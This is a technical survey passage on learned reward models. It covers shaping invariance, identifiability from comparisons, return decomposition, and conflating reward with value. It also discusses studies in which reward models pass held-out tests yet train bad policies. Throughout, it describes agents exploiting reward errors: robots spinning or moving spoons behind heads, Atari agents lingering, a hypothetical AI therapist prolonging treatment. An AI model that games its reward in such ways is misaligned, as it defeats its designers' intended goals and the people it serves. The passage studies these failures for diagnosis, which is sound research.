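These changes preserve the ranking because scaling multiplies every policy's expected return by the same number, redistribution leaves it unchanged, and shaping shifts it by the same amount for every policy. Conversely, any two rewards that rank all policies identically differ only by these changes. The proof uses visit counts again, this time discounted. A policy's expected return is a linear function of its counts, and the counts that policies can achieve form a convex set. Two linear functions that rank a convex set identically must be the same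 on that set up to a positive factor and a constant. So after scaling, the two rewards differ by something that is worth the same to every policy. Every policy's counts satisfy the constraint that arrivals in a state match departures from it, and the step rewards that have the same total for every policy because of this constraint are exactly the shaping terms.

The guarantee applies to only one environment. If the action above led to A 90% of the time in a new building, its average reward would be 9 under one scheme and 1 under the other.

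Skalse and Abate also characterize the larger set of changes that preserve only the optimal policies, which is a weaker guarantee. Suppose three actions have intended rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and learned rewards of 10, 0 and 9. The best action is the same, but if training fails to find it, the policy will choose the worst action instead of the second best. Since training often falls short of the optimum, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking.

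### Time limits, clips and discounts

Shaping is harmless only if the term for the last state disappears. Consider a robot that moves from a depot to a doorstep, where it can either wait or deliver a parcel. Delivery earns 10 and ends the run. Let the potential be 30 at the doorstep and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The last column of this table shows what happens if a designer leaves γ out of the shaping term but still trains the policy with γ = 0.9:

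| | Intended | Shaped | Shaped without γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for moving to the doorstep | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| Reward for each step of waiting | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward for delivering | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Discounted return, delivering at once | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Discounted return, waiting forever | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Discounted return, waiting until a five-step limit | 0 | 17.7 | 30 |

The shaped reward in the middle column works when runs have no time limit. The robot gets 27 for reaching the doorstep, but the small penalties for waiting eventually cancel all of it. With a limit of five steps, the run ends before that happens, and the robot keeps 0.9⁵ × 30 = 17.7, which is more than it gets for delivering. Delivering becomes the better choice again only with a limit of 12 steps or more. A designer can avoid the problem by making the potential depend on the time left, so that it falls to zero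 when time runs out.

The more troubling reward, in the last column, has an undiscounted total of 10 for every run that ends in a delivery, however long the robot waits first. This matches the intended total, so a log of completed deliveries would show perfect agreement. But with a discount, the robot can collect 30 now and postpone the −20 forever, so it never delivers. This mismatch can arise in practice because methods that fit step rewards to totals often use undiscounted sums and then train the policy with a discount.

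The end term also reappears in short clips. If one clip shows the robot moving to the doorstep and another shows it delivering, the intended reward scores the delivery higher, 10 to 0, but the harmless shaped reward scores the move higher, 27 to −20. So a reward can fail a test on clips even though it ranks all policies correctly. The result also depends on how people judge the clips, since they may give credit for a promising final position as well as for what happened.

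### What comparisons of runs can determine

Skalse and colleagues ask what a designer could learn about the reward from unlimited data. They assume a finite environment, runs that never stop, and labels that follow a known formula. Because runs never stop, a finished task stays in its final state and earns no further reward. For noisy comparisons, the formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model.

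| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with a potential of zero in all starting states; rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states; rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments of runs | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
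| Noiseless comparisons of all fragments | The scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, more than that |

Fragments determine so much about the reward because they can be single steps, and a single step can even be compared with an empty run. With complete runs, all the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

People who never make mistakes provide less information than people who make them at random. The size of the gap between two runs can be inferred from how often a noisy judge prefers one over the other, whereas a perfect judge reveals only their order. Suppose a safe action earns 5, and a gamble earns 0 or 12 with equal probability, for an average of 6. A learned reward that changes the 12 to 8 keeps all three outcomes in order but lowers the gamble's average to 4, so the policy will choose the safe action.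 Skalse and colleagues therefore find that noiseless comparisons of fragments may not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random.

These results don't apply to the delivery robot, because they assume that the data cover every possible run, and the log has no run in which the robot only drives. Skalse and colleagues add that real people are unlikely to follow the assumed formula exactly. In a new environment, transitions that used to be impossible may also become possible, and the data provide no information about their rewards.

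### When totals are enough

With finite data, the totals can still be enough if the log is varied in the right way. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyze a designer who fits step rewards to the totals of logged runs by least squares. They prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated return of any policy π is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

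Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage factor C measures how much more often π takes an action in a state than the logging policy did, for the state and action where that ratio is largest.

C concerns single steps. Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the second one. The new policy's complete run is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the logging policy. But it takes each step only twice as often, so C is 2.

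The proof has to deal with step errors that cancel in the total. It relies on the logging policy choosing actions based only on the current state. Past and future are then independent given that state, and so are the errors before and after it. Two independent errors can't always cancel unless each is constant, so the accumulated error must be the same every time a given state is reached. That makes the accumulated error a function of the state, so it is a potential, and the step errors are shaping.

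The delivery log breaks one of these conditions. If the robot always hands over a parcel when it reaches an address, driving on from an address never appears in the log, and C is infinite for a policy that drives on. If both steps were available in a single state, the robot must have kept track of its last step to keep the counts equal. A robot that chose between them at random would have produced some runs with unequal counts, which would have exposed the error.

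Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons between runs, but the bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. When two runs have very different returns, people almost always choose the better one, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. The bounds also require the intended reward to be among the candidates.

The result is less helpful for language models. If the state is all the text so far, covering every state means covering every text, so counting single steps no longer has an advantage. But if two step rewards have equal undiscounted totals on every possible complete text, they can differ only by shaping, because the error accumulated so far depends only on the text so far. The danger therefore comes from texts outside the data, where the totals may differ.

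Other work finds a larger benefit from labeling steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives conditions under which labels on outcomes alone require about n/ln n times as many examples as labels on steps, where n measures the size of the problem. For n = 12, that is 4.8 times as many. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who ignore factors that grow polynomially with the length of a run and measure coverage differently. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that outcome labels can show whether a step was correct only if correct and incorrect steps lead to different outcomes. They can't reveal a flawed step in a proof if the flaw never affects the final answer.

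### How learning methods choose among step rewards

A method that learns from totals has to settle on one set of step rewards even when many fit equally well. Efroni and colleagues use least squares with a small penalty on large rewards:

$$\hat r=(D^\top D+\lambda I)^{-1}D^\top g.$$

On the delivery log, this gives about +1 for a handover and +1 for a drive, the smallest pair of rewards that adds up to 2. That is better than swapping the two, but it still rewards pointless driving.

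They solve this by adding an exploration bonus to policies whose visit counts differ from those in past runs, so the agent soon tries driving without delivering. A single run with one drive returns −1, and since the two rewards add up to 2, a handover must be worth +3. For S states, A actions and runs of H steps, they prove that if the agent knows how actions change the state, the total reward lost over K runs grows no faster than SAH√K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per run therefore shrinks toward zero. Computing the best policy with this bonus is intractable in general, so they also offer a practical version that adds random noise to the estimated rewards but has a weaker guarantee.

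This approach assumes that step rewards depend only on the state and action, that they add up to the total, and that someone will provide a reliable total for whatever the agent tries. The last assumption fails for an auditor who has only a fixed log.

Methods for larger problems go by the name of return decomposition. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, train a network to predict a run's total from a random sample of K of its T steps, by adding up their rewards and multiplying by T/K. They prove that this is the same as fitting the full total with an added penalty of

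$$T^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where the variance is taken over the steps within a run. The method therefore prefers to spread credit evenly. For a ten-step run with a total of 10, giving 1 to each step has no penalty. Giving all 10 to one step has a penalty of 900 if K = 1, 100 if K = 5, and 0 if K = 10. On the delivery log, the method would also settle on +1 for each kind of step.

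Ren and colleagues call the unpenalized problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer totals than steps. They tested the method on simulated robots learning to move from a single score at the end of each run of up to 1,000 steps. With K = 64, it generally beat earlier methods, and in most tasks it also beat a version without the penalty. This is good evidence that spreading credit evenly suits walking and running, where most steps contribute something, but weaker evidence that it suits tasks where a few steps decide the outcome. The policy also kept generating new runs with new totals, so any error it exploited could show up in the data.

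*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cuts each run in two at a random point and trains a network to score the two parts so that their scores add up to the total. A step's reward is the average amount by which it raises the score of the run so far. A part's score can depend on the order of events, unlike a sum of separate step rewards. But the average is over runs of the current policy, so the step rewards must change with the policy. An older method, RUDDER, uses the differences between successive predictions of the final total as step rewards.

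### Telling harmless differences from harmful ones

Jenner and colleagues provide a simple check for small environments. After putting the two rewards on the same scale, the auditor takes two different two-step paths with the same start and end, and adds up the discounted step errors along each. If the errors are pure shaping, the two sums must be equal. For example, if the delivery robot could drive or make a handover without changing its state, then with γ = 0.9, two drives would have a total error of 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 and two handovers would have −7.6, so the errors wouldn't be shaping. If any two steps from the same state can lead back to a common state one step later, passing this check on every such pair of paths proves that the errors are shaping.

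A more general test compares advantages. In the *STARC* paper, Skalse and colleagues show that replacing each step reward with the action's advantage under some fixed reference policy removes all shaping and redistribution, and they use this to build distances between rewards. Combined with the theorem on rankings, this result implies that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if their advantages under that policy differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every action in every state.

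At the doorstep, let the reference policy always deliver. With no time limit, the three rewards in the earlier table give:

| | Value of delivering now | Value of waiting one step, then delivering | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Shaped | −20 | −21 | −1 |
| Shaped without γ | −20 | −18 | +2 |

The shaped reward passes the test even though its step rewards look nothing like the intended ones. The version without γ matched the totals perfectly but fails. If there is a time limit, the state has to include the time left. The multiple also has to be the same in every state. If the learned advantages were twice the intended ones in one state and five times in another, the learned reward could misrank a policy that gives up something in the first state to gain something in the second.

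To run this test, an auditor needs a trusted score for complete runs and a way to restart the system from a chosen state, but not the intended step rewards. From that state, the auditor takes each available action, lets the reference policy finish the run, and compares the average scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 200 runs per action to detect a difference of 1 between two actions. The test also has to include actions that the logging policy never took, which for the delivery robot means driving on from an address without handing over the parcel.

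## What happens when a reward model pays for promising situations instead of results?

Suppose someone compares two short clips of the delivery robot. In the first, it stands at a customer's door with the parcel. In the second, it waits at a traffic light across town. Neither clip shows a delivery, but most people would prefer the first because a delivery is likely to follow. The standard method for fitting a reward model assumes that people judge only the rewards within a clip, so it can fit this preference only by assigning a reward to standing at the door. A policy trained on that reward model can collect the reward repeatedly by staying there.

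Rewarding a state for being promising confuses its reward with its value, which includes the rewards expected later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward and value, and show that even a small amount of it can make the worst possible policy look like the best.

### Do people judge clips by what comes next?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of how people choose between clips. In the standard account, people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within the clips. In the alternative, they compare regret, here meaning how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. If actions have certain outcomes, a clip σ that runs from state s₀ to state s_T has

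$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=V_*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V_*(s_T)\Big),$$

where V_* is the value of a state under an optimal policy. The formula takes what the agent could have expected at the start, and subtracts what it collected and what it can still expect at the end.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. But the steps toward the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. When outcomes involve chance, Knox and colleagues define regret as minus the sum of the actions' advantages, which leaves out luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

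The researchers tested both accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a 10-by-10 grid, a delivery van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost small amounts along the way. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts and practiced driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 participants. On held-out choices, the regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

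This is good evidence that prospects influence people's choices, although neither model predicted individual choices well. The effect on the resulting policies was smaller. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with fewer than about 100 choices, but both models always did with about 180 or more. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data to help the partial-return model. Without that part, the partial-return model did worse than a random policy.

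### How value turns into reward

Marklund and colleagues use a slightly different choice model, from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. People judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, the rewards within it plus the value of its last state. The probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

$$P(h\succ h')=\sigma\big(B(h)-B(h')\big),\qquad B(h)=V_*(s_T)+\sum_{t<T} r(s_t),$$

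where B is the bootstrapped return and σ is the logistic function again. Unlike regret, B doesn't take the value of the starting state into account. The standard fit leaves out V_* and adds up a learned reward r̂ over all the states in each clip.

One of their three theorems shows that, with unlimited data, the fit then learns V_* plus a constant. It assumes that each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and that these comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states. The shared first state cancels out, so people choose with probability σ(V_*(s₁) − V_*(s₁′)), while the fit predicts σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)). These probabilities match only if r̂ and V_* differ by the same amount in both states. With longer clips, the fit learns some mixture of reward and value.

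To measure the mixture, Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

for some c > 0, some k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which don't affect the ranking of policies in their setting. They acknowledge that real learned rewards will rarely fit this formula exactly.

### A three-state example

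Their main example has a common state, a middle state and a goal. In the first two, the agent can move on or stay. Moving on from the common state succeeds only 1% of the time in the version below, but moving on from the middle state always leads to the goal. The goal always leads back to the common state.

| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
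| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Share of steps if the agent always moves on | 98.04% | 0.98% | 0.98% |

The shares follow from the length of a trip. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns an intended reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step. The middle state is valuable because it saves the 100-step wait, which is worth about 100 × 0.186 = 18.6.

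The learned reward is close to 90% reward and 10% value. With β = 0.102, the formula gives 0.898 × (−1) + 0.102 × 18.6 = 1.0 for the middle state and 0.898 × 20 + 0.102 × 19.8 = 20.0 for the goal. The correlation between the learned and intended rewards across the three states is 0.996, but the two rewards favor different policies:

| Policy | Intended reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
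| Always move on | 19/102 = 0.19 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the middle state and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The policy that maximizes the learned reward stays in the middle state, which is the worst possible outcome. The agent can spend nearly all of its steps in the middle state but at most about 1% at the goal, so a small error in the middle state's reward outweighs the large reward at the goal.

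The problem would not show up in data from an agent that follows the best policy. Weighting the states by how often that policy visits them only lowers the correlation to 0.995. Every complete trip has an intended total of 19 and a learned total of 21, so the totals of runs made up of complete trips are perfectly correlated. The advantage test from the previous section detects the problem. When the reference policy is to always move on, one extra step in the middle state has an advantage of −1.19 under the intended reward and +0.79 under the learned one.

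In this version, the best policy changes once the learned reward for the middle state exceeds about 0.2, which corresponds to β of about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy if the goal's reward M is large enough and the chance ε of leaving the common state is small enough. Their third theorem covers a learned reward equal to the value function plus a constant, as in the fit above. In that case, the worst policy wins whenever

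$$M>\frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2},$$

which for ε = 0.01 means any M above 1.01. But such a reward would be easier to detect, because with M = 20 its correlation with the intended reward across states is only 0.51.

The theorems about the worst policy cover only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever agents can't visit high-reward states often but can stay in or keep returning to states with high value and low reward.

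### What annotators taught Atari agents

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs a program chose the better clip by the game score, but in some, human contractors chose. The contractors were told to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips, but they still rewarded behavior they thought would bring good results later. Ibarz and colleagues think this helped in Beamrider, the only game where training on human labels worked better than training on the program's.

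It hurt in three other games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes favored dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Labeling mistakes also contributed to the poor result there. The contractors seemed to favor clips in which the agent explored in particular directions, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behavior. This happened even though the contractors labeled new clips throughout training, so fresh feedback doesn't necessarily fix this kind of error, since people who prefer promising clips will probably keep preferring them.

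Marklund and colleagues point to two other failures in these experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder it had to use to reach a key. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Both resemble the three-state example, but they are weaker evidence about human judgment because the reward models had apparently learned from the program's labels. The failures seem to come from tests in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing, since a model fitted to whole clips can reward the frames just before the points were earned.

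Ibarz and colleagues' results for Q*bert show how adding up rewards can hide errors like these. When rewards were summed over 1,000 steps, the reward model trained on human labels matched the score well, but over 25 steps it missed distinctions such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. The researchers judged that this mattered little in Q*bert.

### The case that such rewards are useful shaping

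Designers often reward progress on purpose, because an agent that gets feedback early learns faster. On this view, a reward that reflects human expectations is a helpful guide. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) develop this argument most fully in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They argue that if people judge clips by regret, the standard fit learns the optimal advantage of each action instead of the value of each state.

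An action's optimal advantage is zero if it is the best one available and negative otherwise, so an agent rewarded with it gains nothing by lingering in a promising state. In the three-state example, staying in the middle state has an optimal advantage of −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policies. No step earns more than 0 and every state has an action that earns 0, so the best possible return is 0, and the agent achieves it by always taking the best action. This holds for any discount factor. Using advantages as rewards is a case of potential shaping, with the value function as the potential.

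They also found that, across 100 simulated grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward. The advantages came from 100,000 error-free comparisons in each grid, far more than people usually provide.

With less data, the learned advantages contain errors, and the best action in a state may score above or below zero. The effect depends on loops, which are sequences of steps that end where they began. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always finish, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantages as rewards with picking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly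 predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

They reduced the problem by including clips that continue after a run has ended, with the agent collecting nothing. This brought the best action's score closer to zero, but not to zero. They conclude that the standard fit often still leaves an arbitrary bias toward or against finishing.

### When each view is right

The two sides agree that people consider the future, but they disagree about how people treat a clip's starting point. Unlike the regret model, the bootstrapped-return model gives a clip credit for starting in a promising state. Knox and colleagues' main analysis of human choices combined the starting and final values into a single quantity, so it doesn't show how much people correct for the starting value.

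The risk also depends on whether the learned reward takes the agent's action into account. If two clips start in the same state and outcomes are certain, both models predict the same choice. A reward that depends on the action can reproduce such choices by using advantages, but one that depends only on the state has to use values. Ibarz and colleagues gave their reward model the last four game frames but not the agent's action, which is closer to the riskier, state-only case.

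Conflation also does more harm when the policy gives more weight to distant rewards. In the three-state example, an agent that maximized only the next state's learned reward would behave perfectly. From the middle state it would choose 20 over 1, and from the common state it would choose a 1% chance of 1 over nothing. With the learned rewards of 0, 1 and 20, the best policy moves on if the discount factor is below about 0.96. With the full value function as the reward, it moves on only if the discount factor is below about 0.06.

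This makes conflation less worrying in the usual training of language models, which scores one answer at a time and doesn't add up scores over a conversation. An annotator who prefers an answer because it will help later in the conversation then provides useful information. Knox and colleagues argue that the regret model justifies this setup, because an agent that optimizes one choice at a time should maximize advantages. However, their human data come from the delivery grid, not from conversations.

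Adding up scores over a conversation could bring the problem back. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from transcripts of professional therapy. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a promising early step, so it earns a reward. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more by repeating one-minute exercises than by moving on to the longer ones needed for a cure.

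Even exact advantages are safe only if people understand the environment. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. That person thinks moving left from the leftmost cell is an excellent action. A policy trained on the resulting reward will keep pushing against the wall. Their comparison of the methods, assuming unlimited data, shows when each one recovers a reward that matches the person's goals:

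| How people choose | Fit assumes partial return | Fit assumes advantages | Fit assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By advantages, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By advantages, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The last column describes their remedy, which fits a reward function and a value function together so that the value function can absorb people's expectations. They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

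Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the expected future was then the same for both and canceled out. An auditor can likewise ask people to compare clips that end in the same state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead proposes training and interfaces that lead people to judge clips by a chosen rule, such as partial return. The experience with the Atari contractors suggests that telling people to judge visible outcomes is not enough.

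## Have reward models passed held-out tests and then trained bad policies?

Yes, this has happened both in simulation and on a physical robot, and something similar happens with language models. In the clearest cases, researchers fitted a reward model, confirmed that it predicted held-out comparisons, and trained a policy on it, but the policy failed at the task.

Such a failure can have three causes:

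- **Pooling:** the test mixes many easy comparisons with a few that matter to the policy, and the reward gets those few wrong.
- **Missing coverage:** the test contains nothing like the behavior the policy ends up with.
- **The optimizer:** the reward is good enough, but training fails to find behavior that scores well on it.

Researchers can detect pooling by splitting the test results by type of comparison, and missing coverage by comparing the policy's behavior with the test data. To check the optimizer, they can use the learned reward to score both the bad policy and a known good one. If the bad policy scores higher, the problem is in the reward rather than the optimizer. They can also run the same optimizer on the intended reward and see whether it produces a good policy.

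### Accurate rewards, failing robots

In 2022, Tien and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this problem, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-part arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

Each task had a known intended reward, which supplied the labels in place of human judgments. To get varied trajectories, the researchers made an expert policy act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Comparing 324 trajectories with one another gave 52,326 labeled pairs for fitting the reward, and another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 pairs for testing it. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the intended reward, and averaged the results over three repetitions:

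| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the intended reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned return of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

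The last two rows show that the optimizer did not cause the failures. In every task, the learned reward gave a higher return to the policy that did badly than to the one that did well.

A fourth task, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, shows why this check is necessary. With the same number of comparisons, the learned reward ranked 99.7% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it got only 36% as much intended return as the other policy. The other policy scored 816 under the learned reward and this one scored 191, so the optimizer had failed to find behavior that the learned reward would have scored highly. Tien and colleagues expect that more careful training would have worked.

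In Feeding, the error came from a sign. The intended reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in any direction. The learned reward instead depended on the signed difference between the two positions, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. With made-up numbers:

| Position of the spoon | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
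| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two rewards agree. The learned reward correctly scored feeding above spilling, but it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, so it encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. States with high joint speeds had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The policy could then collect a large reward by spinning much faster than any arm in the data. Joint speed is a distractor feature, an input that plays no part in the intended reward. Removing all the distractors from the reward's input greatly improved the Reacher policy, and it did worse the more distractors the researchers left in. Removing the distractors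 didn't help in Feeding, because the intended reward depends on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Pooling may have made these tests look easier than they were. If each level of randomness supplied equally many trajectories, about 84% of the pairs compared runs from different levels, such as an expert run and a random one. But the main fault was missing coverage. Hardly any runs went behind the head, so splitting the results by level wouldn't have exposed the Feeding error.

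Tien and colleagues compared a reward fitted to clean labels with one fitted to noisy labels. The noisy-label reward was closer to the intended reward on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.136, versus 0.165 for the clean-label reward) but farther from it on the states that the policies visited (0.164 versus 0.130). Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

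Higher test accuracy sometimes came with better policies in these experiments. As the number of comparisons for Feeding rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 89.1% to 96.0% to 97.6%, and the policy's success rate rose from 5.7% to 43.7% to 60.3%. But in Itch Scratching, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.8% while the success rate stayed below 2%. That task requires a particular combination of contact, movement and limited force. The policy improved greatly only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

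A learned reward can also fail for a reason unrelated to coverage, which is that its input lacks necessary information. In one version of Feeding, the reward's input left out the food. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the intended reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so the policy itself didn't need that information.

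### Wrong rewards can still train good policies

Michaud, Gleave and Russell examined earlier, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), how a learned reward function computes its output. In their simplest experiment, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and 0 otherwise. They fitted a reward function directly to these rewards, using images from an expert's runs.

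An agent that reaches the goal covers it, so the goal disappears from the image. The learned reward relied on this, giving about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 when one was. The researchers confirmed this by editing the images. Deleting the goal raised the reward to nearly 1 even though the agent had not reached it, and adding many goals made the reward negative. On the original task, the learned reward still closely matched the intended one.

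Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners. Reaching one goal left the other visible, so the learned reward gave about 0 for a success instead of 1. Yet the policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the intended reward, probably because every other state now got slightly less than 0, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Missing coverage had made the reward values wrong without changing which behavior scored highest. In a thought experiment, they point out that the same reward would fail if the grid contained an object that destroys all the goals, because the agent would head straight for it.

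Their results on the Atari game Seaquest are harder to interpret. The learned reward relied mainly on the score shown on the screen, and its output became much noisier when they removed the score. The return of a policy trained on it fell from 712 to 540. But the return of a policy trained on the intended reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the faulty reward can't fully explain the drop. The policy trained on the learned reward did worse even with the score on the screen, and the returns alone don't show whether the reward or the optimizer was the cause.

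### Robot videos that look like progress

Newer robot reward models take a video and a written instruction and score how well the robot is doing. Many start from vision-language models, which process both images and text. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such reward models on real robot videos that human evaluators had rated. For each task, they counted how often a reward model put two attempts in the same order as the evaluator:

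| Type of task | Ordering accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

Random guessing would get 0.5, so an average over all tasks would hide how little these models could tell about tool use.

The models also gave rising scores during failures. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a nearby bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models gave it high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate, and two of the models continued to raise their scores. Researchers often test such models by checking whether scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would pass that test perfectly.

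Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data. To test this, they showed one of the models examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failed attempts raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, but they didn't train a policy on any of these rewards.

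Other papers describe similar mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. It gave only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened a drawer. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a competing model, reports that the RoboReward model often gave full marks when a robot moved the wrong object instead of the bowl. These mistakes occurred during reinforcement learning, when they could reinforce the wrong behavior.

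Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that Robometer has the same problem and measured what it does to a policy. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper drawer further in 14.1%. The researchers then trained the policy on Robometer's scores or, as a control, on the simulator's own signal of task completion:

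| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought the training on Robometer was going well.

Robometer had also passed the usual test. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But against wrong-drawer failures, successes won only 54% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average, and wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures:

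$$0.85\approx 0.17\times 0.54+0.83\times 0.91$$

The 0.91 rate comes from comparing successes with other failures, in which the robot usually accomplished little. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall rate would still have been about 0.76.

This is the clearest case of pooling among these studies. The test used the policy's own attempts, including many wrong-drawer failures, so missing coverage can't explain the good overall number. In the control, the same algorithm with the same budget and the right reward increased success and almost nothing else, so the optimizer wasn't the cause either.

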